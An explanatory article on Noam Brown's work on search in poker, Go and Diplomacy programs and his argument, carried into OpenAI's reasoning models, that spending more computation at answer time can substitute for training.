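# Noam Brown after CICERO: his move to OpenAI and the case for letting language models think longer

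## What did poker, Go and Diplomacy teach Brown about planning?

Noam Brown is a research scientist at OpenAI who earlier co-created Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and CICERO, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. His work on games convinced him that a program can gain more from computing before each move than from any training run its makers could afford, and he later argued the same about language models like ChatGPT.

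Every game-playing program has a policy, the rule (often a neural network) that gives its immediate choice of action in each situation. A chess player who glances at the board and moves is relying on policy alone. Search, or planning, means working out the consequences of possible actions at the moment of decision. Search uses inference-time compute on every move, which is the computation a trained system does while choosing a move or producing an answer.

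Many programs learn their policy through self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, the goal of self-play is an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each shape at random a third of the time. Two-player poker also has an equilibrium strategy, but it is far more complicated. A player who follows it breaks even against a perfect opponent and makes money whenever a weaker one errs. In an interview for Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown said he wanted that guarantee because people are good at finding a bot's weaknesses. He aimed for a policy that would hold up even if opponents knew it in full.

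### The bot that never stopped to think

Brown started his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 and worked on poker with his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm. Research groups entered bots in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve, so the groups solved a smaller version of the game. They sorted the roughly 2.5 billion possible hands on the last betting round into "buckets" of similar hands and played every hand in a bucket the same way. The number of buckets was comparable to the number of parameters in a neural network, and more buckets meant a finer strategy.

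The contest became a race to build bigger models. In the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Brown recalled going from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000. Each year's model beat the previous one, and his group won in 2014.

The next year the group's bot, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals for $120,000 in prize money. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *RL for LLMs*, Brown's 2026 Stanford lecture slides. The big blind is a forced opening bet, and poker players measure winnings in it.

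During the match, Brown was struck that the professionals took time to think in difficult spots, sometimes five seconds and sometimes a minute, while Claudico acted instantly. Both had prepared beforehand, Claudico by training for about two months on a thousand processors. After the match, Brown worked out how much search would have helped the bot. He told No Priors that adding it was equivalent to making the model and its training about 100,000 times bigger. Three years of his own scaling work had achieved a factor of about 100.

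### Checking the factor of 100,000

Brown's Stanford slides credit the scaling plot to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) and describe the setting only as "a medium-sized poker game", which rules out full no-limit hold'em. The paper has two smaller games that could fit, both with few bet sizes: flop hold'em, which stops after two betting rounds, and turn hold'em, which stops after three. Both are small enough that the researchers could compute exploitability exactly, meaning how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when it faces an opponent who responds to it perfectly.

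Readers can reconstruct the scaling comparison from the preprint's tables, although the preprint contains no scaling plot and no factor of 100,000. The numbers below are exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower is better. The last column uses the search variant that generally did best.

| Game | Buckets | Precomputed strategy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
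| Small flop hold'em | 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.9 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In turn hold'em, using a hundred times as many buckets only halved exploitability, while adding search cut it to a sixth with no extra buckets. If each further hundredfold increase also halved exploitability, a 200-bucket strategy without search would need between 100,000 and 200,000 times as many buckets to match the same strategy with search. This is Brown's figure or close to it, and turn hold'em is the only game in the paper that yields it.

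Search helped much less in flop hold'em. There, the 30,000-bucket strategy without search did slightly better than the 200-bucket strategy with it, so adding search helped less than using 150 times as many buckets. In a larger version of flop hold'em, search helped about as much as using a little over 100 times as many buckets.

The turn hold'em figure also extrapolates from a trend through only three points. Turn hold'em has about 55 million distinguishable card situations for each betting sequence. Multiplying 200 buckets by 180,000 would give most of those situations their own bucket, leaving very little error from bucketing. The real curve must therefore fall faster than the extrapolation somewhere, which would make the true factor smaller. So 100,000 is a fair order of magnitude for one mid-sized game under a generous assumption, but not for poker in general, and it excludes the computation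 used by the search itself.

### How Libratus and Pluribus searched

Chess programs had used search for decades, but search was hard to apply to poker because the cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm explain the problem with a toy game. Player 1 sees a coin land and can sell it or keep it. Selling earns Player 1 50 cents if the coin shows heads and loses 50 cents if it shows tails. If Player 1 keeps the coin, Player 2 guesses the side, and Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and earns a dollar if it is wrong. Player 2's best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters. If the two sale prices are swapped, the best plan is to guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing stage is unchanged. A program that analyses only the guessing stage cannot find the best plan, because that plan depends on what Player 1 could have received by selling.

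Libratus, the successor to Claudico, dealt with this in four steps.

1. Before the match it computed a "blueprint", an approximate equilibrium strategy for a simplified game. The method, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays the game against itself over and over. For each action it keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much better that action would have done than what the program actually did, and it then picks actions in proportion to their positive regret. In a two-player zero-sum game the average of all these rounds of play approaches an equilibrium strategy.
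2. During a hand it followed the blueprint for the first two betting rounds.
3. On reaching the third round it built a detailed model of the rest of the hand, with no bucketing of cards, and solved that on the spot. For each hand the opponent might hold, the model included a way out: the opponent could decline to play on and collect what the blueprint estimated that hand to be worth. This ties the new solution to the rest of the game, which is exactly what the coin example calls for.
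4. After every further bet by the opponent it solved the remainder again, using the actual amount. Earlier bots rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest one they knew. In a test on flop hold'em the rounding method had an exploitability of 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, against 119 for the best form of re-solving.

Re-solving without the way out in the third step often worked well. But in the larger flop game with 30,000 buckets, it made a good strategy worse, raising exploitability almost tenfold, from 41 to 397.

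In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four specialists, with $200,000 at stake. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, at a statistical significance of 99.98 percent. That was almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico's loss. Search does not explain all of the improvement, because Libratus also had a blueprint from an improved algorithm.

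The search also took a lot of computing power. In *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides for his doctoral thesis, Brown says that training took 3 million core-hours, or about $100,000, and that Libratus ran on 1,200 processor cores during play. If those cores had run around the clock for all 20 days, they would have used 576,000 core-hours, about a fifth as many as training.

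Pluribus, which followed in 2019, played six-handed poker. Solving to the end of the hand would have taken too much computation, so it looked only a few moves ahead. Chess programs do this by stopping at some depth and using an estimated value for each position, but with hidden information a position has no single value. Brown's slides show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium strategy is 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, and every throw is worth zero against it. A program that looks one move ahead and uses those zeros will rate every mixture as equally good, including one with 80 percent rock, against which an opponent can win 0.6 points a round by switching to paper. Pluribus therefore gave each stopping point several values, to allow for different ways the opponents might play on from there.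 In a test game, exploitability fell as the number of values per stopping point rose.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against 15 top professionals, with one bot and five people at each table. It won with a significance above 95 percent after the researchers used statistical techniques to reduce the role of luck, which is weaker evidence than Libratus had. Pluribus is more remarkable for how little computing it needed, costing under $150 to train and running on 28 processor cores. Brown told No Priors that the result would have been possible 20 years earlier if anyone had known the method. *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* describes Modicum, a master-level poker program that Brown built with even less hardware, a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

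### Go, and what it would cost to play without search

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by self-play. Given a position, its neural network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches by simulating many continuations. Each simulation favours moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there. The program then usually plays the move that the simulations visited most.

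AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network always played its most probable move and reached 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 scored 3,739 in the same comparison. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts 5,185 at more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which places the network without search below them.

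Converting the 2,130-point gap into a factor of training requires assuming that each doubling of training adds a fixed number of points, *g*. Closing the gap then takes 2,130/*g* doublings, or 2^(2,130/*g*) times as much training.

| Assumed Elo gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.3 | 2.6 million |
| 120 | 17.8 | 220,000 |
| 128 | 16.6 | 100,000 |
| 150 | 14.2 | 19,000 |
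| 200 | 10.7 | 1,600 |

A factor of 100,000 thus corresponds to about 128 points per doubling. The factor depends exponentially on this assumption, so even modest changes to it have a large effect. Raising it from 100 to 200 points per doubling makes the factor more than a thousand times smaller.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how strength rises with compute in a different game, Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, strength rose by 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 150 per doubling. At that rate, closing the Go gap would take roughly 18,000 times as much compute.

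Jones also measured the exchange between training and search directly. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training made up for cutting search about fifteenfold, so search had no proportional advantage. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to require far less compute than training. The result is still compatible with Brown's case for search, because a single move takes very little compute compared with a training run. A thousandfold increase in search can therefore be practical when a thousandfold increase in training is not. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. The advantage of search also depends on how often people use the system, since training happens once but search is repeated for every move.

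Applying Jones's exchange rate between search and training in Hex to AlphaGo Zero gives another rough check. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so it could run at most about 20,000 in five seconds. At Jones's rate, that much search replaces a roughly 4,500-fold increase in training. The exact figure is unreliable because the rate comes from Hex on a small board, not Go, but it is also well below 100,000.

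There are reasons to suspect error in both directions. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that AlphaGo Zero improved very little over a long final stretch of its training, so more training of the same network might never have closed the gap. It also suggests that much larger networks might have scored better for the same training time, if the trend it found in simpler games holds for Go. In addition, the "network without search" learned by imitating the results of search, which ran 1,600 simulations per move in every training game. A network trained without search would presumably score below 3,055, but comparing the finished program with and without search can't show this.

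After all this, the gap is still large, but its exact size in units of training is unknown and could be anywhere from the low thousands to the millions.

### Why Diplomacy broke the recipe

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Promises aren't binding. Self-play fails in this game because players need allies to make progress.

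Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that, with enough computation, self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. But in a game that involves cooperation, it may settle on a policy that works perfectly with copies of itself and badly with people, and no amount of computation fixes this. For example, programs that learn to negotiate only with each other can end up with a private code. The same thing happens with moves, since a bot may expect an ally to support a certain attack when human players consider a different move obvious, and the humans will then find someone else to work with. The researchers had seen this happen with a self-play program that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly against several people at once, even with no talking allowed.

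Self-play had worked in six-player poker, even though that game, like Diplomacy, has more than two players. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this may be because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Brown acknowledged in his thesis slides that with more than two players, an equilibrium is hard to compute and may not be worth playing, yet the same algorithms did well in practice. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he argued against people who expect self-play to lead to superintelligence, saying that the defensive policy it finds stops being useful outside two-player zero-sum games.

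Copying people is no solution on its own. The team had records of 125,261 online games, some 40,000 of them with dialogue, but most of the players were mediocre and an imitator inherits their mistakes. Imitation also proved brittle, because a model can pick up accidental links between what players write and what they do. CICERO therefore planned against a model of human behaviour. For each player, its planning algorithm looked for a policy that scores well on

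expected value − λ × (distance from the imitation policy),

where the imitation policy is a network's guess at what a person would do, given the board and the conversation so far, and λ sets how strongly the prediction sticks to it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In practice the algorithm multiplies the human probability of each action by exp(value/λ) and averages over many rounds. Suppose people choose move A nine times as often as move B, but B is worth more. If the difference in value equals λ, the odds for A drop from 9 to 1 to about 3 to 1. If the difference is five times λ, the prediction swings to B by about 16 to 1. CICERO thus expected people to follow habit in small matters and self-interest in large ones.

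CICERO then chose its own best reply to these predictions, with much less pressure to play like a human. The value estimates it used came from self-play, which the researchers kept close to human behaviour with the same penalty.

CICERO generated its messages last, basing each one on the moves it currently planned for itself and the recipient, a method known as intent conditioning. It revised the plan whenever it sent or received a message. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically harmful. Experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 game situations and found 93 percent consistent with the plan, compared with 83 percent for a model that saw the board but not the plan. Consistency with the current plan does not establish that a message was honest.

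Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who weren't told when a game included an AI. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played five or more. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. CICERO played at a strong human level, but not a superhuman one, and the five-minute negotiations left people little time to notice odd messages. Its planning was also shallow, because when it reasoned about dialogue it considered only the current turn's moves and ignored how a message might affect a relationship later.

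Brown's three kinds of search had very little in common. AlphaGo Zero's method, which he borrowed as an example, needs exact rules to simulate and a reliable estimate of who is winning. The poker method has to track every hand an opponent might hold. That is manageable with 1,326 possible two-card hands, but Brown told Latent Space that it becomes unworkable in a game like Stratego, where 40 hidden pieces can be arranged in far too many ways to track. CICERO needed a large archive of human games. In February 2023 Brown told Imbue that the search in poker and Go was "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general way to use inference-time compute was still missing.

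## Why did Brown move to OpenAI, and what did he argue about language models?

Brown was still at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, when he began saying in public that language models lacked what had made his poker bots strong. The No Priors interview came out in early February 2023 and the Imbue interview on 9 February. When the No Priors hosts asked what he would work on next, he named "the reasoning problem". He wanted models to plan their way through complex problems in any domain, using something as general as the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT.

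On 6 July 2023, Brown announced on Twitter that he had joined OpenAI. He wrote that he would look for a truly general version of the methods he had used in games, and that if he succeeded, language models might one day be 1,000 times better than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. He didn't define "1,000 times better", and he conceded that such models might also be 1,000 times slower and more expensive to run. By October, his biography for *CICERO* (2023), a talk at Stanford, described his work at OpenAI as multi-step reasoning and self-play in language models.

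Brown has mostly explained the move through that research question. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded after o1 came out, he said he joined with the idea that ChatGPT replied very fast without really thinking, while game programs did much better when they had time to think. He had also heard that OpenAI cared above all about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, but doubted it. On his first day, chief executive Sam Altman laid out the company's priorities to all the staff, and Brown came away convinced that AGI really was the goal. His colleague Hunter Lightman recalled that their early one-to-one meetings all seemed to be about inference-time compute.

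Brown told Latent Space in June 2025 that OpenAI worked like a startup and could pool its resources behind one large bet, while other labs had worked more like universities. He said this to explain OpenAI's success with large models and didn't give it as his reason for joining.

### From a penny to a million dollars

Brown made parts of his argument in the two February interviews, the July thread and *Strategic Games*, a Stanford CS25 lecture mainly about CICERO. Put together, the argument has five steps.

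1. Training costs can't keep rising for long. In February 2023 Brown guessed that the largest models had cost about $50 million to train. He expected a $500 million model within a year or two, and thought a government or a very large company might pay for a $5 billion one. A $100 billion model seemed unrealistic to him, which left training perhaps two more orders of magnitude.
2. Answering a question costs almost nothing. A chatbot took about a second to reply, at a cost of about a penny, and Brown saw nobody scaling that up.
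3. In poker and Go, a little time to think had done the work of far more training than anyone could pay for.
4. A general way to spend more computation on each answer would therefore give language models a new dimension of scaling.
5. Some answers are worth a very high price. Brown's usual examples were a life-saving drug and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

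He told No Priors that the proof would be worth it even at a million dollars per token. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a 10,000-token proof would cost $10 billion, twice as much as the most expensive training run he thought plausible. According to an automated summary on TubeGraph of his interview with the investment firm Redpoint, he later compared a one-penny ChatGPT query with the millions of dollars people might pay to solve a crucial problem for society, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude.

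People often told Brown that scaling had always worked, so the labs should keep scaling. He agreed that a big enough Go network, trained for long enough, would in theory beat experts without any planning, and objected only to how much scaling that would take. In the Stanford lecture, he explained that he got his factor of 100,000 for Go from a gap of around 2,000 Elo points and a rule of thumb that gaining 120 points requires doubling either model size and training or the amount of search.

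By this rule, as in Jones's Hex experiments, search has the advantage over training only because it uses so little compute to begin with. On Brown's figures, 100,000 times a $50 million training run is $5 trillion, while 100,000 times a one-penny answer is $1,000. Search would remain cheaper for up to five billion of these $1,000 answers. But few everyday questions are worth $1,000, which is why Brown's argument depends on its last step, about proofs and drugs. The comparison also holds only if language models can trade training for thinking at the same rate as Go programs, which evidence from games can't establish.

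Researchers can miss a gain this large, as they did in poker, and Brown gave several reasons for this in his Stanford CS25 lecture. Poker research had grown out of game theory and reinforcement learning, so its researchers had a different background from people who worked on chess and Go. Search made every experiment more expensive and more unpleasant to run. The annual competition limited the computing a bot could use during play, so entrants had little reason to try search. And it was natural to guess that search would help by a factor of ten or so, which didn't seem worth the trouble.

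Brown was still arguing from games in 2024. On 23 May, less than four months before o1's release, he gave a distinguished lecture at the University of Washington titled *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*. In the abstract, he proposed to show how much the breakthroughs in poker, Go and Diplomacy each owed to planning, and then to discuss what the same research could do for machine learning in general.

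### No tree search for text

Brown admitted from the start that nobody knew how to make language models perform better by thinking longer. The best-known method for turning thinking time into strength was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to simulate how a game might continue. Brown had worked on poker and Diplomacy, where the method doesn't work. He told the No Priors podcast that people underestimated how specialised it was because it works in chess and Go, the classic games for testing such methods.

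Tree search is awkward to apply to text. A Go program chooses from a short list of legal moves, and the rules determine who has won. A language model can continue a paragraph in practically endless ways, and it has no rule for judging whether a line of reasoning is going well. When someone at the Stanford lecture asked what space a program would search, Brown said it was board positions in Go and could be possible sentences in language. He didn't want to get into methods, because "nobody really knows yet".

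He also used the word "search" more broadly than game programmers do. In the lecture he said that the real value of search was that it could improve performance by using more computation. That definition includes methods with no look-ahead, so it made his goal easier to reach. It also weakened the comparison with Go, because the benefit of one algorithm in a board game is poor evidence of how much some unspecified procedure would help a language model.

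Elad Gil, one of the No Priors hosts, questioned the demand for generality, saying that the human brain has specialised parts for vision and emotion and that AI might also need different systems. Brown replied that he was committed to the goal and not to any technique. He accepted that a separate method for each domain would bring some progress, but he expected something general to overtake it eventually. He was following an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that make use of computation win in the long run, and that search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit. Brown thought the field had done a great job of making learning general, but that search was not yet as general.

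### Thinking step by step, and taking a vote

Two simple methods already let a language model use more computation on a question. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which Brown credits to Wei and colleagues (2022) in his Stanford slides. The user adds an instruction such as "let's think step by step", and the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer answer uses more computation, and each step can build on earlier ones.

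Brown told No Priors it was "kind of shocking" how effective such a simple idea was. But he thought the model was only reproducing the kind of reasoning people had written down in its training data. He wanted to know whether a model could improve on that reasoning as it went through each step, but said he didn't want to speculate about how.

The other method is majority voting, which has the model attempt the same problem many times and takes the most common final answer. Brown's example is Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics. Majority voting raised its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on Brown's talk, gives two possible reasons. The attempts are correlated, so they may repeat the same mistake, and the right answer is not always the most common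 one.

Suppose a model gets the right answer to one problem in 30 percent of its attempts, and the other 70 percent are spread over many different wrong answers. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost certainly win the vote. On a second problem the model is also right 30 percent of the time, but it makes one particular mistake 40 percent of the time. More attempts then make the vote more certain to pick that mistake. The overall score therefore levels off at the share of problems where the right answer is the model's most common answer.

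A hundred attempts at a penny each cost a dollar, so voting stopped helping after spending rose by at most two orders of magnitude, whereas Brown was hoping for about eight.

Minerva's results also suggest how much a better way of choosing answers could improve on voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who built Minerva, had a 62-billion-parameter version attempt each MATH problem 256 times. At least one attempt reached the right answer on 84.5 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 43.4 percent. A perfect judge of the attempts would have almost doubled the score. The higher figure overstates the model's ability, because with 256 tries some right answers will be lucky guesses or the product of bad reasoning. Still, the model often produced the right answer but could not identify it.

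### Which questions reward more thought

Brown later made this difference between producing an answer and recognising one central to his account of reasoning. Speaking to Sequoia Capital, he contrasted a Sudoku puzzle with the question of what the capital of Bhutan is. A Sudoku with 30 numbers given has 51 empty squares, and there are more than 10^48 ways to fill them with digits. Checking a finished grid only means looking along nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. With enough time, anyone could solve the puzzle by trying possibilities. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could think for two years and be no closer. (Brown, who had chosen the example, didn't know it either.)

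He called this a generator-verifier gap and said problems range from those where checking is far easier than solving to those where it is just as hard. On Latent Space, he gave a person's date of birth as another case where thinking helps little. A model without web access might work out roughly when the person lived, but it can't deduce the date.

Brown's own examples of highly valuable answers differ widely in how easily they can be checked. Mathematicians, or a proof-checking program, can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to find one. But as Brown pointed out in 2025, it takes a long time to learn whether a new drug extends life and whether it has terrible side effects. Even if a model spent millions of dollars on thinking, its candidate drug would still have to go through trials. He had also suggested to No Priors that a general reasoning method might write a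 prize-winning novel, but there is no agreed test a model could use to check its drafts. The argument from games therefore applied best to mathematics and to code that a computer can test.

Being able to check answers easily isn't enough either. Brown told Sequoia Capital that, given unlimited time, a computer could go through every possible proof in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, and eventually find the right one. To be useful, a model has to come up with promising candidates much sooner, which depends on its pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

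Brown thought that the methods behind reasoning models would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. On Latent Space, he gave the example of a pigeon, which could think about chess for a thousand years without getting any better at it. People had tried chain of thought on very small models and seen no real benefit, while larger models did improve. Brown said he hadn't done the measurements to know whether the ability to benefit appears suddenly or develops gradually.

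Simple probability shows why a weak model gains so little. If attempts are independent and a perfect checker reviews each one, a model with a one in ten chance of being right on each attempt has better than even odds of succeeding within seven attempts. A model with a one in a million chance needs about 700,000 attempts to pass even odds. Extra thinking can replace training only once a model has been trained enough to produce a good idea occasionally.

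### Ten years or three

Brown had not expected a general reasoning method soon. Over a meal in late 2021, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then its chief scientist, asked him how far away AGI was. Brown said it was quite far away. He thought that bigger training runs would bring more capable models, but that the money would run out before superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, unless somebody had a quadrillion dollars to spend. Language models also needed a general way to reason, which he considered a huge unanswered research question. According to the TubeGraph summary, he expected it to take at least a decade, when models still struggled to draw a tic-tac-toe board.

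Sutskever agreed that scaling up pretraining would not be enough, but he thought the missing piece might not be hard to find. Brown didn't know at the time that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it with reinforcement learning. After he joined and read Sutskever's internal documents from 2022 and earlier, he was impressed by how clearly Sutskever had seen what was needed. That early work had not produced a reasoning model, but Brown told Latent Space that the later success built on it.

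Many of his new colleagues wanted the same research because they had plenty of computing power but expected to run out of training data first, and they hoped reinforcement learning would get more out of the data they had. Brown had told No Priors that data might not be the bottleneck, and he cared about the method as a way to use more computation. He later thought it did both. He has also said that he was wrong about the timing, since he had expected the problem to take at least a decade and it took two or three years.

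## Did o1 and its successors bear the argument out?

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that scores well, which makes that behaviour more likely. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's post accompanying the release, gave few details of the method but included two graphs. One plotted accuracy against the computation spent on reinforcement learning, the other against the computation spent on answering. In both, accuracy rose steadily as computation multiplied.

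The second graph showed the effect Brown had hoped to find in language models. He told Sequoia Capital that it mattered more than anything the preview could do, because the new way of scaling was still largely untapped.

OpenAI also published scores on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States.

| Model and method | Average solved, of 15 | Score |
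|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 1.8 | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1, majority vote of 64 attempts | 12.5 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a trained scoring model | 13.9 | 93% |

The jump from 12 to 74 percent combines the effects of extra training and more time to think. The three o1 rows differ only in what happened after training. Using about a thousand times as much computation on each answer removed nearly three quarters of the remaining errors.

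The gains were uneven. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and maths, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on visual puzzles, found that o1-preview's scores were only modest. Brown explained o1's strength in science and maths by saying that those problems tend to be much easier to check than to solve.

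### Backtracking without a tree

A language model writes one token after another, and Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman had doubted that he would ever see one abandon a bad line of reasoning. The team had long discussed how to build in that ability. Then they tried what Brown called a baseline, having the model think for longer, and the ability appeared without anyone designing it. When the model got stuck on a maths problem, it wrote that something was wrong and looked for another approach. It also outscored every specialised maths system that Lightman and his colleagues had built.

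The principle of the poker work carried over, but its algorithms did not. OpenAI announced no search algorithm for o1 like those in Libratus or AlphaGo Zero. The model explores alternatives within a single stream of text.

Because OpenAI kept its training method secret, the best public evidence on how such models work comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an experiment in which a pretrained model was rewarded mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model's AIME score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps.

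The R1 researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search and listed it among their failures. When they capped the number of ways each step could continue, the search tended to settle on mediocre answers, and they struggled to train a network that could judge unfinished reasoning. R1 shows that a model can achieve performance similar to o1's without tree search, though one lab's failure doesn't prove that the method can't work for text.

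Brown also saw a parallel between language models and the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games before improving through reinforcement learning and search. He thought researchers had undervalued that first step because AlphaZero later did so well without it. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an interview by Francois Chaubard, he said that learning from scratch had not worked well in the video game StarCraft. For language models, pretraining on human text had proved too useful to give up.

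Brown's clearest contribution to o1 was persistence. Lightman recalled that Brown asked several times during the project why they didn't let the model think for longer. When they did, it improved, and Brown looked at them as if it was odd that they hadn't already. But Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI on mathematical reasoning, and Sutskever's early work came before Brown joined. Brown credited the company's leaders, who kept investing after years of research in which much had failed. When the host of No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) called him a pioneer of the method, he replied that he had played a part, "among many others".

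### From seconds to 10,000 agents

The first reasoning models worked on a question for seconds or at most a few minutes. OpenAI's o3 often took several minutes in 2025, and that July an experimental OpenAI model worked for hours on the International Mathematical Olympiad and reached the gold-medal standard. Brown told No Priors that by June 2026 GPT-5.5 could think productively for weeks on some benchmarks. This required scaffolding, outside software that organises repeated calls to a model.

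Additional computation brought diminishing returns. On the visual puzzles where o1 had done poorly, an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation.

The next obstacle was the time models took to answer. Brown told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody wants to wait three years for a reply (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). He is now working on a way around this, in which many agents, or copies of a model that can use tools, tackle a problem together. This wastes some computation because no single agent knows everything the others have found. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of the same interview, Brown said that on some benchmarks four GPT-5.6 agents finished in half the time at twice the price. He said that web research divides up easily and mathematics fairly well, but he suspected that novel-writing hardly does.

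OpenAI used this method on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

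1. On 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. It asked some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.
3. Staff moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them that solution. They also passed useful ideas between groups, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
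4. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can break down. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens spent on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model weaker than the one used. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, almost nine orders of magnitude more than a one-penny answer and slightly beyond the range Brown had imagined for society's most important questions.

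The run also shows how parallel work shortens the wait. The agents averaged 13 million tokens each, and one agent writing at that pace would have taken a century to produce the total. But a lone agent might have needed far fewer tokens, because agents working in parallel repeat one another's work. If every fourfold increase in agents halves the time, as in the GPT-5.6 tests, then 10,000 agents are about 100 times as fast as one, and a lone agent would have needed about a year. OpenAI has not tried the problem with a single agent, and according to 许, careful comparisons at this scale would cost too much.

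Brown gave the multi-agent method less than a tenth of the credit. He said the success came mainly from OpenAI having trained a general and very powerful model, which could also work for a long time. In this account, training matters much more than in his poker story, where adding search to the same bot made most of the difference.

Another 2026 result is better evidence that thinking time can substitute for training. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Brown told No Priors that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also do this with enough scaffolding and computation. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.5, though, because once people know that a conjecture is false, they can have a model work only on disproving it.

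### The Riemann forecast

In early 2023, Brown suggested that a model might prove the Riemann hypothesis within five years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

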